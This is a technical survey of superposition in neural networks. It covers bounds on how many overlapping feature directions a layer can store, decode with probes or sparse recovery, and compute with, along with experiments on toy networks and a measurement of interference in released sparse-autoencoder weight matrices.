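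Coherence guarantees much less than this, because it describes only pairs. For a group of 2k directions, it bounds the distortion by (2k−1)μ, as if all the overlaps added up. For a million random directions at width 4,096, the largest overlap is about 0.11, so the bound for groups of 40 is 4.3, which is useless. The actual distortion in a typical group is about 0.2. David Donoho and Michael Elad's classical coherence condition for basis pursuit is (2k−1)μ < 1. A simple cut-off already works under the same condition, so coherence alone can't show any benefit from the search. The Welch bound limits the coherence guarantee to about √d/2 active features, although basis pursuit may recover more.

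### Inputs that no decoder can tell apart

If two inputs produce the same activations, no amount of computation can separate them. The simplest cause is two features sharing a direction, since a decoder cannot tell which of them is active. This can happen even when the average squared overlap is as low as possible. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) point out that several copies of the same d perpendicular axes form a tight frame, which achieves that minimum.

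Collisions can also occur among directions that are well separated in pairs. In four dimensions,

(1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) + ½(1, 1, −1, −1).

All four vectors have length 1, and each vector on the left overlaps each one on the right by ½. The Kerdock directions contain the same pattern at width 4,096, where the sum of 64 suitably chosen coordinate axes equals the sum of 64 other directions in the set. So if a layer uses those 128 directions, a threshold can read every set of up to 32 active features, but no method can read every set of 64.

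Suppose a layer of width d represents more than d features, with up to k active at once. If feature values can be any real numbers and 2k exceeds d, some different combinations of feature values must produce the same activation, because any d+1 directions are linearly dependent. At width 4,096, this limits the number of active features to 2,048, and reaching that limit requires noiseless activations and unlimited precision.

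A cut-off can fail even when no two inputs produce the same activation vector. Borobia and colleagues show that a working probe and cut-off exist for a feature exactly when no weighted average of activation vectors that contain the feature equals a weighted average of vectors that lack it. They find the smallest k at which two such averages meet by solving one linear programme per feature. Sparse recovery can still succeed beyond that point, since it only needs the individual vectors to differ. When the two sets of averages don't meet, noise shorter than half the distance between them can't change the best cut-off's answer.

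### Numerical precision

With unlimited precision, a layer of any width can store any number of binary features. In one dimension, for example, features stored with lengths 1, 2, 4 and 8 give each of their 16 combinations a different activation. Shi and colleagues show that a d-dimensional layer has at most (1 + 2R/h)ᵈ distinct activation vectors if every entry lies between −R and R and values closer than some spacing h are indistinguishable.

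The layer in the running example has far more capacity than this count requires. Identifying one set of 20 features out of a million takes about 338 bits, which would fit in 22 numbers of 16 bits each. A layer of width 4,096 has 65,536 bits at that precision.

But a compact code may need very high precision to read. Li and colleagues describe one that stores k active features in 2k numbers. They number the features from 1 to m, multiply together (y − l)² for every active feature l, and store the coefficients of the resulting polynomial in y. The polynomial is 0 at y = i if feature i is active and at least 1 if it isn't. Its value at i is also a weighted sum of the coefficients, so a single linear probe with a cut-off at ½ can detect whether feature i is active. In the running case this takes only 40 numbers, but some of them can be as large as 10²⁴⁰, and the probe has to distinguish 0 from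 1 after adding them. The code does not contradict the lower bound of Garg and colleagues, because its activations are not a sum of feature directions.

Ordinary near-orthogonal directions tolerate rounding well. Rounding to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, changes each entry by at most 0.4 per cent. The activation vector in the running case typically has length about 4.5, so rounding moves it by at most 0.018. The Kerdock readout tolerates any disturbance up to ten times the size of that movement.

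### Widths for each decoder

The last column gives the running case. The formulas for random sets assume Gaussian directions and are approximate at k = 20.

| Decoder | Active sets and conditions | Width | Running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Every set; error below ε | At most order k² ln m/ε², at least order (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | 43,000 with random directions; 4,096 is enough with Kerdock directions |
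| Probes with a bias and ReLU | Every set; values 0 or 1 | Same lower limit; (2k−1)μ < 1 is sufficient | 4,096 is enough with Kerdock directions |
| Probes with a common cut-off | Random sets; values 0 or 1 | k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m−k)))² | 1,190, or 1,700 for 1% failures |
| Lasso | Random sets | About 2k ln(m−k) | 550 |
| Basis pursuit | Every set; restricted isometry | Order k ln(m/k) | 28,000 by the standard proof |
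| Basis pursuit | Typical sets; non-negative values, no noise | About 2k ln(m/k) | 430 |
| Exhaustive search | Every set; no noise, unlimited precision | 2k | 40 |

### What the next layers could implement

A single layer can implement the rows with probes and a bias, for as many features as it has neurons. To turn the readings into exact zeros and ones, Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses two ReLU steps. The first computes y = ReLU(r − ¼) from a reading r, and the second computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). The result is 0 for readings up to ¼ and 1 for readings of ¾ or more. Readings in between produce fractions, so with these weights the permitted error is ¼ instead of ½. Larger weights would narrow the range of readings that produce fractions.

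Two layers can also carry out a small sparse recovery. For the three directions in a plane, subtracting one feature's raw reading from another's and multiplying by 2/3 gives the exact difference between their values, for example z₁ − z₂. If at most two features are active and no value is negative, then

z₁ = ReLU((z₁ − z₂) + ReLU(z₂ − z₃)).

For the values 1, 1, 0 this gives 1, whereas a single ReLU along the feature's own direction gave ½. The inner ReLU is in one layer and the outer ReLU is in the next. A connection that skips a layer can carry z₁ − z₂ forward.

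Larger problems need repeated rounds. Iterative shrinkage-thresholding, a standard way to solve the Lasso, starts from an estimate of the feature values. Each round subtracts the activations predicted by the estimate from the actual activations, takes the dot product of the remainder with every feature direction, uses the results to correct the estimate, and sets small values to zero. A learned version implements a fixed number of rounds as the layers of a network, and some sparse autoencoders use similar rounds in their encoders. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024) proves that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can carry out algorithms of this learned type. However, the transformer there solves a recovery problem given in its prompt, which is a different task from decoding its own activations. Vompa argues from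 this result that language models could use features too densely packed for linear probes, but adds that how much they do so is unknown.

The main obstacle is the number of candidate features. Each round uses a separate ReLU for every candidate to set small values to zero, which takes a million ReLUs in the running example. A layer with four times as many neurons as its width, a common ratio, has only about 16,000. Adler and Shavit note the same limit in their own constructions, where the network cannot apply a ReLU to the uncompressed list of features because the list has far more entries than there are neurons. Several layers could run this recovery explicitly on a group of thousands of features, such as a cluster with strong overlaps, but not on all million at once. A program outside the network does not have this limit if it knows the directions.

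## Limits on computing with overlapping features

Stored features are useful mainly because later layers compute new features from them. For example, a network might compute "is a question in French" from "is in French" and "is a question". If z₁ and z₂ are the values of these two input features, each 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. This method uses one neuron per new feature. A network computes in superposition if it computes more new features than it has neurons, by spreading each new feature over several neurons and using each neuron for many features.

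The number of overlapping features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width d, but the number of new features it can compute grows at most roughly as d², because a d-by-d weight matrix has only d² parameters to specify how features are combined.

### Counting parameter settings

Adler and Shavit prove this limit in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider a network with a fixed architecture that must be able to compute each task in a large family under some setting of its parameters. Different tasks need different settings, and B bits of parameters allow only 2ᴮ settings, so almost all tasks in a family of T need about log₂ T bits or more.

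The main family consists of ordered lists of ANDs, each combining two input features. With a million input features there are about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and specifying a list of a million ANDs takes 38.9 million bits. Of these, 20.4 million specify which pairs to combine and 18.5 million specify which output each AND belongs to. In general, a list of m ANDs takes on the order of m log m bits. A second family, in which the network only has to rearrange m features in an arbitrary order, also takes on the order of m log m bits, so specifying connections requires this many bits even when the network computes no logic.

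Adler and Shavit convert bits into a width by assuming a fixed number of layers, square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter. The width must then be at least of order √(m log m), so a network of width d can compute at most on the order of d²/log d new features. The bound on the number of bits requires none of these assumptions and holds for any activation function, whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition.

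The table compares this ceiling with a number of features a layer can certainly store. The storage figures use Vompa's guarantee for one fixed set of 20 active features, with a permitted error of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure. The computing figures are for one square matrix of 16-bit parameters, with as many input features as ANDs.

| Width d | Features it can store, at least | ANDs it can compute, at most |
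|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 660 million | 6.1 million |
| 8,192 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 22 million |

Allowing errors lowers the limit only a little. Adler and Shavit test the network on one input per AND, with exactly the two relevant features active. If the network may fail on some fraction of these inputs, the same network can satisfy two tasks that differ on only a few of them, so the proof counts only tasks that differ from one another on more than twice that fraction. With failures allowed on 10 per cent of the inputs, specifying the order of a million ANDs still takes at least 14.5 million bits.

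The bound holds for most tasks in a family, but any particular task may be an exception. A trained language model computes a single function, which might have a short description. Adler and Shavit suggest that the argument would extend to language models if training one architecture on differently shuffled copies of a text always gave different functions, but they have not proved this.

### Giving each AND its own channel

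Adler and Shavit also describe a network that nearly reaches the limit, with a width of order √m log m, when at most two input features are active at once. The network works as follows in the simplest case, where each input feature appears in only one AND.

1. The network stores each input feature on a random set of neurons, whose size is of order log m. Averaging the activations over that set reads the feature, with an error of order 1/log m.
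2. Each AND has its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. The weights add the readings of both input features to every neuron in the channel, and each neuron has a bias of −1. After the ReLU, the channel's neurons are at about 1 if both features are active and at 0 otherwise, apart from chance overlaps with other channels.
3. Averaging over the channel dilutes those stray activations.
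4. The network writes the result to a fresh random set of neurons, and thresholding turns the values into exact zeros and ones, ready for the next layer.

Reading a million features and writing them somewhere else doesn't require a million neurons in between, because both steps are linear and no ReLU separates them. Their matrices can be multiplied in advance into a single d-by-d matrix.

Output channels work for features that take part in at most about m^(1/4) ANDs, or 32 in the running example. A feature that takes part in many more would activate so many channels that they would overlap heavily. For ANDs between two such features, the network instead assigns each feature one random set of neurons and reads the AND from the neurons that the two sets share. A pair with one feature of each kind needs a mixture of both methods, plus a detector that turns off this part of the network when two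 of the features that take part in the most ANDs are active.

That detector fails if a third feature is active. To handle k active features, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the network and randomly assign the inputs to them, so that each pair of active features appears in at least one copy without any other active feature. The copies multiply the width by a factor of order k2ᵏ log m, which is about 290 million in the running case. The construction is therefore close to the lower bound only when very few features are active.

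### Computing every pair at once

A network can also compute about a million ANDs from only 1,415 input features by computing the AND of every pair. When the order of the outputs doesn't matter, this is a single task, so the counting argument sets no limit on it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues call this task the universal AND in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) and show that a surprisingly narrow layer can compute it.

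In their construction, each neuron connects to each input with probability (log m)²/√d. Connections have weight 1 and each neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron responds when at least two of its inputs are active. Any two inputs share about (log m)⁴ neurons, and averaging those neurons' outputs estimates the AND of the two inputs. A third active feature can cause a false response, but only in the few of those neurons that also connect to it. For a fixed number of active features, a width of order (log m)⁸/ε² keeps every estimate within ε of the correct value.

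This width is far below √m, yet it does not violate Adler and Shavit's limit, because each input feature has its own entry and the network does not select particular ANDs or write them out for a later layer. Instead, whoever reads the answers supplies a different probe vector for each pair, and the width does not include these vectors. For inputs that are themselves in superposition, Hänni and colleagues give a width of order √m in their theorem and a weaker m^(2/3) in their abstract, both ignoring logarithms.

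The formulas describe growth for very large m and don't give a practical width for a real layer. Shi and colleagues point out that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features.

### Correcting errors between layers

In a chain of layers, errors in reading old features carry over into the new features computed from them. Each further layer combines those errors again, so they can grow exponentially with depth. Separating present features from absent ones with a cut-off is not enough to compute with them reliably, because some readings may lie arbitrarily close to the cut-off. Hänni and colleagues give an example of two features, each perfectly separable by a cut-off, whose AND no ReLU layer can make separable. They therefore require readings close to 0 or 1, and add layers solely to bring readings back to those values.

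An error-correction layer reads every feature and adds the reading, with a random sign, to a random set of about √(d/k) neurons. Every feature is 0 or 1, so each neuron's total should be a whole number. A staircase-shaped function built from ReLUs rounds the total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, which removes the error if the total was off by less than 1/3. The main remaining errors come from active features that share neurons.

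Hänni and colleagues alternate these layers with layers that compute ANDs. They state that a network of width about m^(2/3)k² and depth 2L can then perform L successive steps of Boolean logic on m features, again ignoring logarithmic factors. At most k features may be active at each step, and the network may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

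Some evidence suggests that language models correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 in which small changes to the activations barely affected the output, and call this weak evidence. Borobia and colleagues cite newer experiments of this kind that suggest large language models correct specific features.

### Why the exponents differ

For a fixed number of active features, the chained networks of Hänni and colleagues handle about d^(3/2) features at width d, while those of Adler and Shavit handle about d². The difference comes mainly from how many neurons each feature occupies. Hänni and colleagues also informally estimate d² in an appendix.

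Suppose each feature occupies c neurons. A neuron then serves cm/d features on average. Each feature's reading has an error of about √(k/d), as in the earlier calculations for random directions, and the errors have random signs. The noise on the neuron is therefore about

√(cm/d) · √(k/d) = √(cmk)/d.

The neuron rounds correctly only if this stays below a fixed tolerance, so m can be at most on the order of d²/(ck). Adler and Shavit use a c of order log m, which gives a limit of d², ignoring logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues use √(d/k), which gives a limit of d^(3/2).

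Readings become less accurate when each feature uses fewer neurons. If each feature uses c neurons, sharing one with another active feature shifts a reading by about 1/c. Hänni and colleagues keep reading errors to about 1/√d, which requires about √d neurons per feature. Adler and Shavit can allow errors of about 1/log m because their thresholds restore exact zeros and ones at every step.

### A million new features

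In the running case, the network has to compute a million ANDs from a million stored features. The table lists each argument's result. The rows for the two constructions indicate only a rough scale, because their unknown constants are set to 1 and the figures for Hänni and colleagues also leave out the logarithms.

| Method | Active at once | Neurons | Parameters per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting limit, one square 16-bit matrix | 2 or more | at least 1,560 | at least 2.4 million |
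| Adler and Shavit, √m ln m | 2 | 13,800 | 190 million |
| Hänni and colleagues, m^(2/3)k² | 2 | 40,000 | 1.6 billion |
| One neuron per AND | 20 | 1,000,000 | 4.1 billion |

For comparison, storing a million features with 20 active takes a width of about 3,060 under the typical-case guarantee. The counting limit requires a smaller width, so the number of parameters doesn't rule out a width of 4,096 at a million features. The limit becomes relevant at higher counts. With the usual four neurons per dimension, a layer of width 4,096 has one matrix from the activations to 16,384 neurons and another back. At 16 bits per parameter, these matrices can specify at most about 43 million ANDs.

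The constructions fall far short of the counting limit when 20 features are active (k = 20). The formula of Hänni and colleagues then gives a width of four million neurons, more than one per feature. The noise estimate above suggests that their construction does need far more than 4,096 neurons. At that width, their error-correction layer would put each feature on about 14 neurons, and the noise on each neuron would be about 4.1, but it must stay below 1/3. By the normal approximation, nearly all neurons would round correctly only at a width close to a million. Other codes may do better, but these constructions do not show that 4,096 neurons can compute a million ANDs with 20 features active.

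One neuron per AND does work, and the stored activation vector can stay narrow. Li and colleagues calculate the width at which neurons with a common cut-off can read the AND of every pair from random Gaussian directions. For large k and randomly chosen active sets, it is

k · (3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m−k)))²,

or about 3,200 in the running case, compared with 1,190 for reading single features. The extra width is necessary because one cut-off has to separate the sum of the two weakest present features from the sum of the strongest present feature and the strongest absent one. With the cut-off fixed halfway, at 3/2, the width rises to about 4,750.

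The results also have to fit into the next activation vector. Li and colleagues point out that if a layer computes the AND of every pair of features, k active inputs produce k(k−1)/2 active outputs, or 190 in the running case. Storing all 5 × 10¹¹ ANDs with 190 active at once would take a width of about 49,000 by Vompa's formula. A network therefore has to keep only a set of new features in which few are active at once.

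### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

These constructions show what suitable weights could do, but training may not find them. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues seemed to have a small example of training finding them. Their network had 50 neurons and 100 inputs, most of them zero on any one example and the rest spread evenly between −1 and 1. Its task was to output the ReLU of every input. A simple strategy is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and always output 0 for the others. The trained network had a lower average squared error than this strategy's 0.083 per input, counting only the examples on which the input is non-zero.

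Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended part of the task in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The original network embedded the inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions and had a connection that carried them past the neurons to the output. Because the directions overlapped slightly, training it was equivalent to training a plain network on targets that added a small weighted sum of the other inputs to each input's ReLU.

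When Bhagat and colleagues removed this mixing, the network no longer beat the simple strategy. A network trained with the mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without the mixing. With random mixing weights, the error fell as the weights' standard deviation increased, up to about 0.03. The evidence against the original interpretation is strong, although Shi and colleagues note that it comes from single training runs. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain what the network had learned instead.

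Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then changed how training penalised errors. They kept 100 inputs and 50 neurons, removed the mixing, and made each input non-zero 2 per cent of the time. Training on the squared error again produced a network that handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, produced one that handled all 100 about equally well. With the squared error, the standard deviation of the error across features was about equal to its mean. With every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8, it was less than 5 per cent of the mean.

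The learned weights resemble the sparse codes in the constructions. Each input activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron responds to 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second input's in every pair they tested. When they rebuilt the network from its pattern of connections and three numbers, the rebuilt network's loss was only 13 per cent higher than the original's.

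The simple strategy had 28 times the loss of the trained network, but the loss is based on the fourth power of the error, which heavily penalises ignoring an input. The even spread of errors and the swapping test are better evidence that the network shares its neurons. It does so with some loss of accuracy. Its outputs are systematically too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 according to Shi and colleagues.

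This is a good but modest example of computation in superposition. The network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, or twice as many functions as neurons. Since d^(3/2) would be about 350 and d² would be 2,500, the experiment can't test either exponent. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies small networks trained on the universal AND, doesn't approach the theoretical limits either, because it restricts the number of neurons but allows plenty of parameters.

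### Existence proofs as models of trained networks

The counting limit applies to trained networks however they learned their weights, as long as the architecture has to be able to learn any task in the family. The constructions are less general. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained the same architecture on the same task and got either a shared or an unshared code, depending only on the exponent in the loss. Language models are trained on a different loss, next-token prediction error, so neither result settles which kind of code they learn.

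A construction can still suggest what to look for in a trained network. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and colleagues later examined the signs of the weights in small networks trained on lists of ANDs and found output channels. Those networks learned the channels in training, so it is reasonable to hypothesize that larger networks do too, though this has not yet been established.

Finding a new feature in a layer's activations is weaker evidence that the network learned to compute it than finding the weights that do so. Hänni and colleagues prove that a suitable linear probe can read the AND of any pair of inputs from a wide enough layer with random weights. A successful probe for "is a question in French" could therefore be reading a combination of "is a question" and "is in French" that the network never learned to compute and that no later layer uses. To rule this out, a researcher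 has to change the feature's value in the activations and check whether the network's output changes as expected.

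## Measuring interference in a trained model

Measuring interference in a trained model requires its feature directions, a way to read them, and a standard of comparison. The theoretical minimum is not enough by itself, because random directions already come very close to it.

### The procedure

The steps below follow a method by Borobia and colleagues, who measure the average interference among m directions in d dimensions, where m is greater than d.

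1. Choose the directions a₁, …, aₘ and scale each to length 1. For an SAE, these are the columns of its output matrix.
2. Choose a probe vector bᵢ for each feature. It can be the direction itself, the SAE's own reading weights, or the best possible probe, which has a simple formula given below.
3. Divide each probe by its gain, bᵢ·aᵢ, so that it reads its own feature at full strength. If the gain is zero, the probe does not read its feature and the measurement fails.
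4. Average (bᵢ·aⱼ)² over all pairs of different features.
5. Divide the result by the Welch minimum for this average, (m−d)/(d(m−1)).
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the same number of random directions at the same width, with the same kind of probe.

The kind of probe matters in step 6. If each random direction is its own probe, the average squared overlap is 1/d and the ratio in step 5 is about (m−1)/(m−d). This ratio is about 2 with two features per dimension, 1.07 with sixteen, and 1.004 in the running case. With the best probes, the ratio for random directions is close to 1 even at two features per dimension.

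For a million features, the full table of inner products has 10¹² entries, but step 4 can be done without it. The sum of the squared entries equals the trace of the product of two d-by-d matrices, b₁b₁ᵀ + … + bₘbₘᵀ and a₁a₁ᵀ + … + aₘaₘᵀ. At width 4,096, each matrix has about 17 million entries. Finding the worst pair still requires the full table.

The average in step 4 counts every pair equally, which suits features that are independent and equally common. For other inputs, Borobia and colleagues show that the expected squared error also depends on how often each pair of features is active together. A researcher with activation data can weight the overlaps accordingly.

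### Why the minimum holds for any probes

The earlier derivation of the Welch bound used each direction as its own probe, so the table was symmetric. With separate probes, the table M has entries bᵢ·aⱼ and may not be symmetric, but a similar argument works.

1. After scaling, every diagonal entry of M is 1, so its trace is m. Its rank is at most d.
2. Any matrix of rank at most d is a sum of at most d terms of the form σuvᵀ, where u and v have length 1 and σ is positive. This is the singular value decomposition. The trace of each term is σ(u·v), which is at most σ, so the values of σ add up to at least m.
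3. The squared entries of M add up to the sum of the σ². At most d numbers with a sum of at least m have squares that add up to at least m²/d.
4. The diagonal accounts for m of this total. Removing it and dividing by the m(m−1) other entries gives (m−d)/(d(m−1)).

Better probes can therefore lower the interference for a given set of directions, but they can't bring the average below the Welch minimum.

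The scaling in step 3 of the procedure is essential because the proof requires every diagonal entry to be 1. Without it, shrinking the probes can make the interference arbitrarily small. Borobia and colleagues give an example with three directions at 120° in a plane, where the probes are the directions themselves multiplied by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20. The largest interference entry is 0.05, a tenth of the Welch bound of 0.5, but each probe's response to its own feature is only 5 or 10 per cent of full strength. Scaling each gain to 1 raises every interference entry to 0.5.

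An optimiser will also lower interference by shrinking the probes if the gains are unconstrained. In 36 runs that minimised interference this way, the probes shrank almost to zero, and in 25 of those runs at least one gain was too small to scale. When the researchers held the gains at 1 and left the directions and probes otherwise free, the final interference averaged 1.0006 times the minimum over 60 runs.

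### Leverage

For a given set of directions, the best probe for feature i is the one with gain 1 and the least total interference. Let F = a₁a₁ᵀ + … + aₘaₘᵀ, and assume that the directions span the space. The squared inner products of a probe b with all m directions add up to bᵀFb. Since b·aᵢ = 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

1 ≤ (bᵀFb)(aᵢᵀF⁻¹aᵢ).

The second factor is the feature's leverage, hᵢ = aᵢᵀF⁻¹aᵢ, so bᵀFb is at least 1/hᵢ. The probe b = F⁻¹aᵢ/hᵢ reaches this minimum. The feature itself contributes 1 to bᵀFb, so the minimum interference is 1/hᵢ − 1.

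The earlier proof that capacities add up to at most d used leverage as the upper limit on each feature's capacity. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all m features add up to exactly d. A feature with leverage 1 can be read with no interference, while one with low leverage lies in a part of the space that many others share.

With the best probes, the ratio in step 5 becomes

R = (1/h₁ + … + 1/hₘ − m) / (m(m−d)/d).

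Write c = d/m for the average leverage. Since the leverages add up to d, a little algebra gives

(1/h₁ + … + 1/hₘ) − m²/d = the sum of (hᵢ−c)²/(c²hᵢ) over all features.

The left side is the excess over the minimum, and the right side measures how unevenly the features share the space. R is therefore 1 exactly when every feature has leverage d/m. Because hᵢ is in the denominator, a feature with unusually low leverage adds more to the excess than one with unusually high leverage.

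For example, three vectors in a plane at 120° to one another each have leverage 2/3 and a minimum interference of ½. The total is 1.5, which equals the theoretical minimum of 3(3−2)/2, so R = 1.

If the first two vectors are both (1, 0) and the third is (0, 1), the leverages are ½, ½ and 1. Any probe for one of the first two features responds to the other at full strength, so each has an interference of 1. The third has none, so the total is 2 and R = 2/1.5 = 4/3. These values are the same for any third vector that points along a different line from the first two, because the best probes adjust to its angle.

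Adding a copy of the third vector makes the arrangement worse, because every feature now has a duplicate it can't be told apart from. Yet all four leverages are ½, and the total interference is 4, the minimum for four vectors in a plane, so R falls back to 1.

### What a ratio near 1 means

A ratio near 1 does not show that training has found an efficient arrangement. The four vectors in two coinciding pairs have such a ratio even though their arrangement is useless, and random directions have one without any training. Borobia and colleagues generated seven sets of random directions, with widths from 576 to 4,096 and between 4.5 and 85 directions per dimension. With the best probes, their ratios were between 1.0000 and 1.0005, because random directions spread over the space so evenly that every leverage is close to d/m.

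The best-probe ratio also doesn't count overlap that a suitable probe can remove. Suppose there are 50,257 random directions at width 768, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, all tilted towards a common axis so that their average overlap is 0.27, the figure Luisto measured for GPT-2's token vectors. If each direction is its own probe, the average squared interference is about 57 times the minimum. With the best probes, the ratio is still close to 1 because they can exclude the common axis.

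Reporting the result for the probes in use alongside R is therefore useful. Dividing that result by R shows how much of the interference comes from a poor choice of probes.

### Forty released sets of directions

Borobia and colleagues applied the best-probe measurement to 40 published weight matrices. Twenty-four are the output matrices of SAEs trained on models from the Qwen, Pythia and SmolLM2 families. The other 16 come from LFM2.5-350M, a small language model, and contain the weights through which its neurons add to the activations. These 16 matrices are sets of neuron directions and were not trained as dictionaries of features.

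All 40 trained sets of directions had more interference than random sets of the same shape, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. A random set would therefore have been easier to read linearly, on average, than any of the trained ones. This is not very surprising, because SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from a few latents and does not reward even leverage.

The highest ratio, 1.2018, comes from an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, a model of width 4,096. If the latents were split into two equal groups with separate dimensions, this ratio would mean that one group had only about 30 per cent of the dimensions. With 20 randomly chosen latents active at full strength, the typical error in a reading is modestly higher than the theoretical minimum, at about 0.074 compared with 0.068.

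Low leverage also limits what a probe with a cut-off can detect. If hᵢ is at most ½, the other features can reproduce aᵢ as a weighted sum whose absolute weights total at most √((m−1)hᵢ/(1−hᵢ)). If the number of features that may be active is at least this bound plus 1, the feature fails the earlier weighted-average test, so no cut-off can work for every active set.

In the running case, at least one of the million features must have leverage d/m or less, so cut-offs cannot detect every feature in every set of up to 66, however the directions are arranged. With the Kerdock directions, they can do so for sets of up to 32.

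By the same test, all 40 matrices reach guaranteed failure sooner than random directions of the same shape, by between 4 and 40 active features. Borobia and colleagues point out that this does not independently confirm the first result, since both follow from the same leverages. The result also concerns the worst feature on the worst set of active features, so it does not predict errors on ordinary text.

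Training an SAE might produce uneven leverage whatever the input. To check this, the researchers used two SAE collections from EleutherAI, a research group. One was trained on SmolLM2-135M and the other on a copy of that model with random weights, using the same method, text and ten layers. The SAEs for the random copy had ratios of 1.0038 to 1.0065. Those for the trained model had ratios of 1.0105 to 1.1351, higher at every layer. Most of the excess therefore depends on what the model has learned, although this is only one pair of models.

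The number of latents had little effect on the ratio. Three SAEs for the same layer of Pythia-160m, with about 4,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents, had ratios of 1.067, 1.075 and 1.073. The layer mattered more. For Qwen3-8B, the ratio was 1.08 at layer 4, 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at layer 30. All three Qwen models had their highest ratio at a middle layer and their lowest at the deepest layer measured, but SmolLM2-135M and LFM2.5-350M did not show this pattern.

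Latents that never activate complicate these comparisons because their directions still change the leverage of the other latents. Two SAEs that behave identically can therefore get different scores. Removing the unused latents first would solve this, but it requires activation data, and Borobia and colleagues used only the weights.

### Networks trained with different losses

The same researchers trained 400 small networks on the task Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used, which is to compute the ReLU of every input with fewer neurons than inputs. The table gives results for two inputs per neuron. The detection limit is the number of active features at which, in the worst case, some feature first becomes undetectable by any probe and cut-off. The limit is averaged over networks, and it can be a fraction because it comes from weighted averages of inputs.

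| Width | Ratio, squared error | Ratio, fourth power | Ratio, untrained | Detection limit, squared error | Detection limit, fourth power | Detection limit, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.019 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.010 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.005 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

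The large ratios for squared error fit the earlier finding that this loss produces networks that handle half the inputs and ignore the rest. At width 50, the ratio would be about 18.7 if 50 inputs had a leverage of 0.974 and the other 50 had 0.026. Borobia and colleagues attribute the effect to very unequal lengths among the feature directions. These lengths affect the ratio here, but the study of released matrices scaled every direction to length 1, so its ratio of 1.2 can't be compared with the 18.6 found here.

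The networks trained on the fourth power of the error were closer to the minimum than untrained ones, but only by 2 per cent at width 50 and 0.2 per cent at width 400. The benefit of training was much clearer in the detection limit, which rose by between 1.3 and 1.8 active features. This gain grew up to width 200 and then shrank. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so the widest ones may have needed longer.

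Another experiment shows that minimizing interference does not always give the best task performance. The researchers fixed a set of random input directions and trained only the output weights. At width 100, the trained weights had 1.9 times as much interference as the lowest-interference probes, but their task loss was 4.7 times lower. When the researchers trained the input and output weights together, the output weights came within about 2 per cent of the least possible interference and also did well on the task.

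### The estimate of 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimates that Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta with a width of 4,096, has room for about 40 million nearly perpendicular directions. The estimate combines two steps:

1. Calculate the cosine between every two of the model's 32,000 token vectors. Add twice the standard deviation to the mean, which gives 0.0645, and take this as the overlap that the model tolerates.
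2. Put 0.0645 into a formula that relates the number of directions to the largest overlap between any two of them.

The two steps treat overlap differently. The first uses the mean plus two standard deviations, and most pairs fall below that value. If the cosines roughly follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of them, or 12 million pairs of tokens, exceed it. The formula in the second step allows no pair to exceed the limit.

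This mismatch undermines the argument that training packs vectors better than chance. Guha fitted a formula to the largest overlap among random vectors. At an overlap of 0.0645 and width 4,096, the formula allows only about 277 vectors, far fewer than the 32,000 tokens, so Guha concludes that training packs vectors much more densely than random placement does.

But random vectors pass the same test by an even wider margin. At width 4,096, their cosines have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/64, so the mean plus two standard deviations is about 0.031. The formula for random vectors allows fewer than four vectors at that overlap, so by the same reasoning 32,000 random vectors would be packed thousands of times more densely than random vectors can be. The largest overlap in such a set is actually about 0.09, and the formula correctly allows 32,000 vectors at roughly that overlap.

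Llama 2's token vectors score 0.0645 on the statistic Guha uses, while random vectors score 0.031. The token vectors are therefore further from perpendicular than random ones, so the result is no evidence that training packs them better than chance.

A separate experiment in the same paper does show that optimisation can beat chance. Guha started from random vectors and adjusted them to reduce the sum of their overlaps raised to a power between 40 and 60, which mainly penalises the largest ones. The widths ran from 32 to 4,096 and the number of vectors from 2,000 to 32,000. The results closely fit the formula

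μ² = 1.293 · ln(m/d) / d.

Pushing 32,000 vectors apart at width 4,096 gives a largest overlap of about 0.025, compared with 0.09 for random vectors and a Welch bound of 0.0146. This is consistent with Luisto's result at width 768, where pushing vectors apart also gave much better sets than drawing them at random. The experiment does not show that language models find such sets, because their training loss has no term that penalises the largest overlap.

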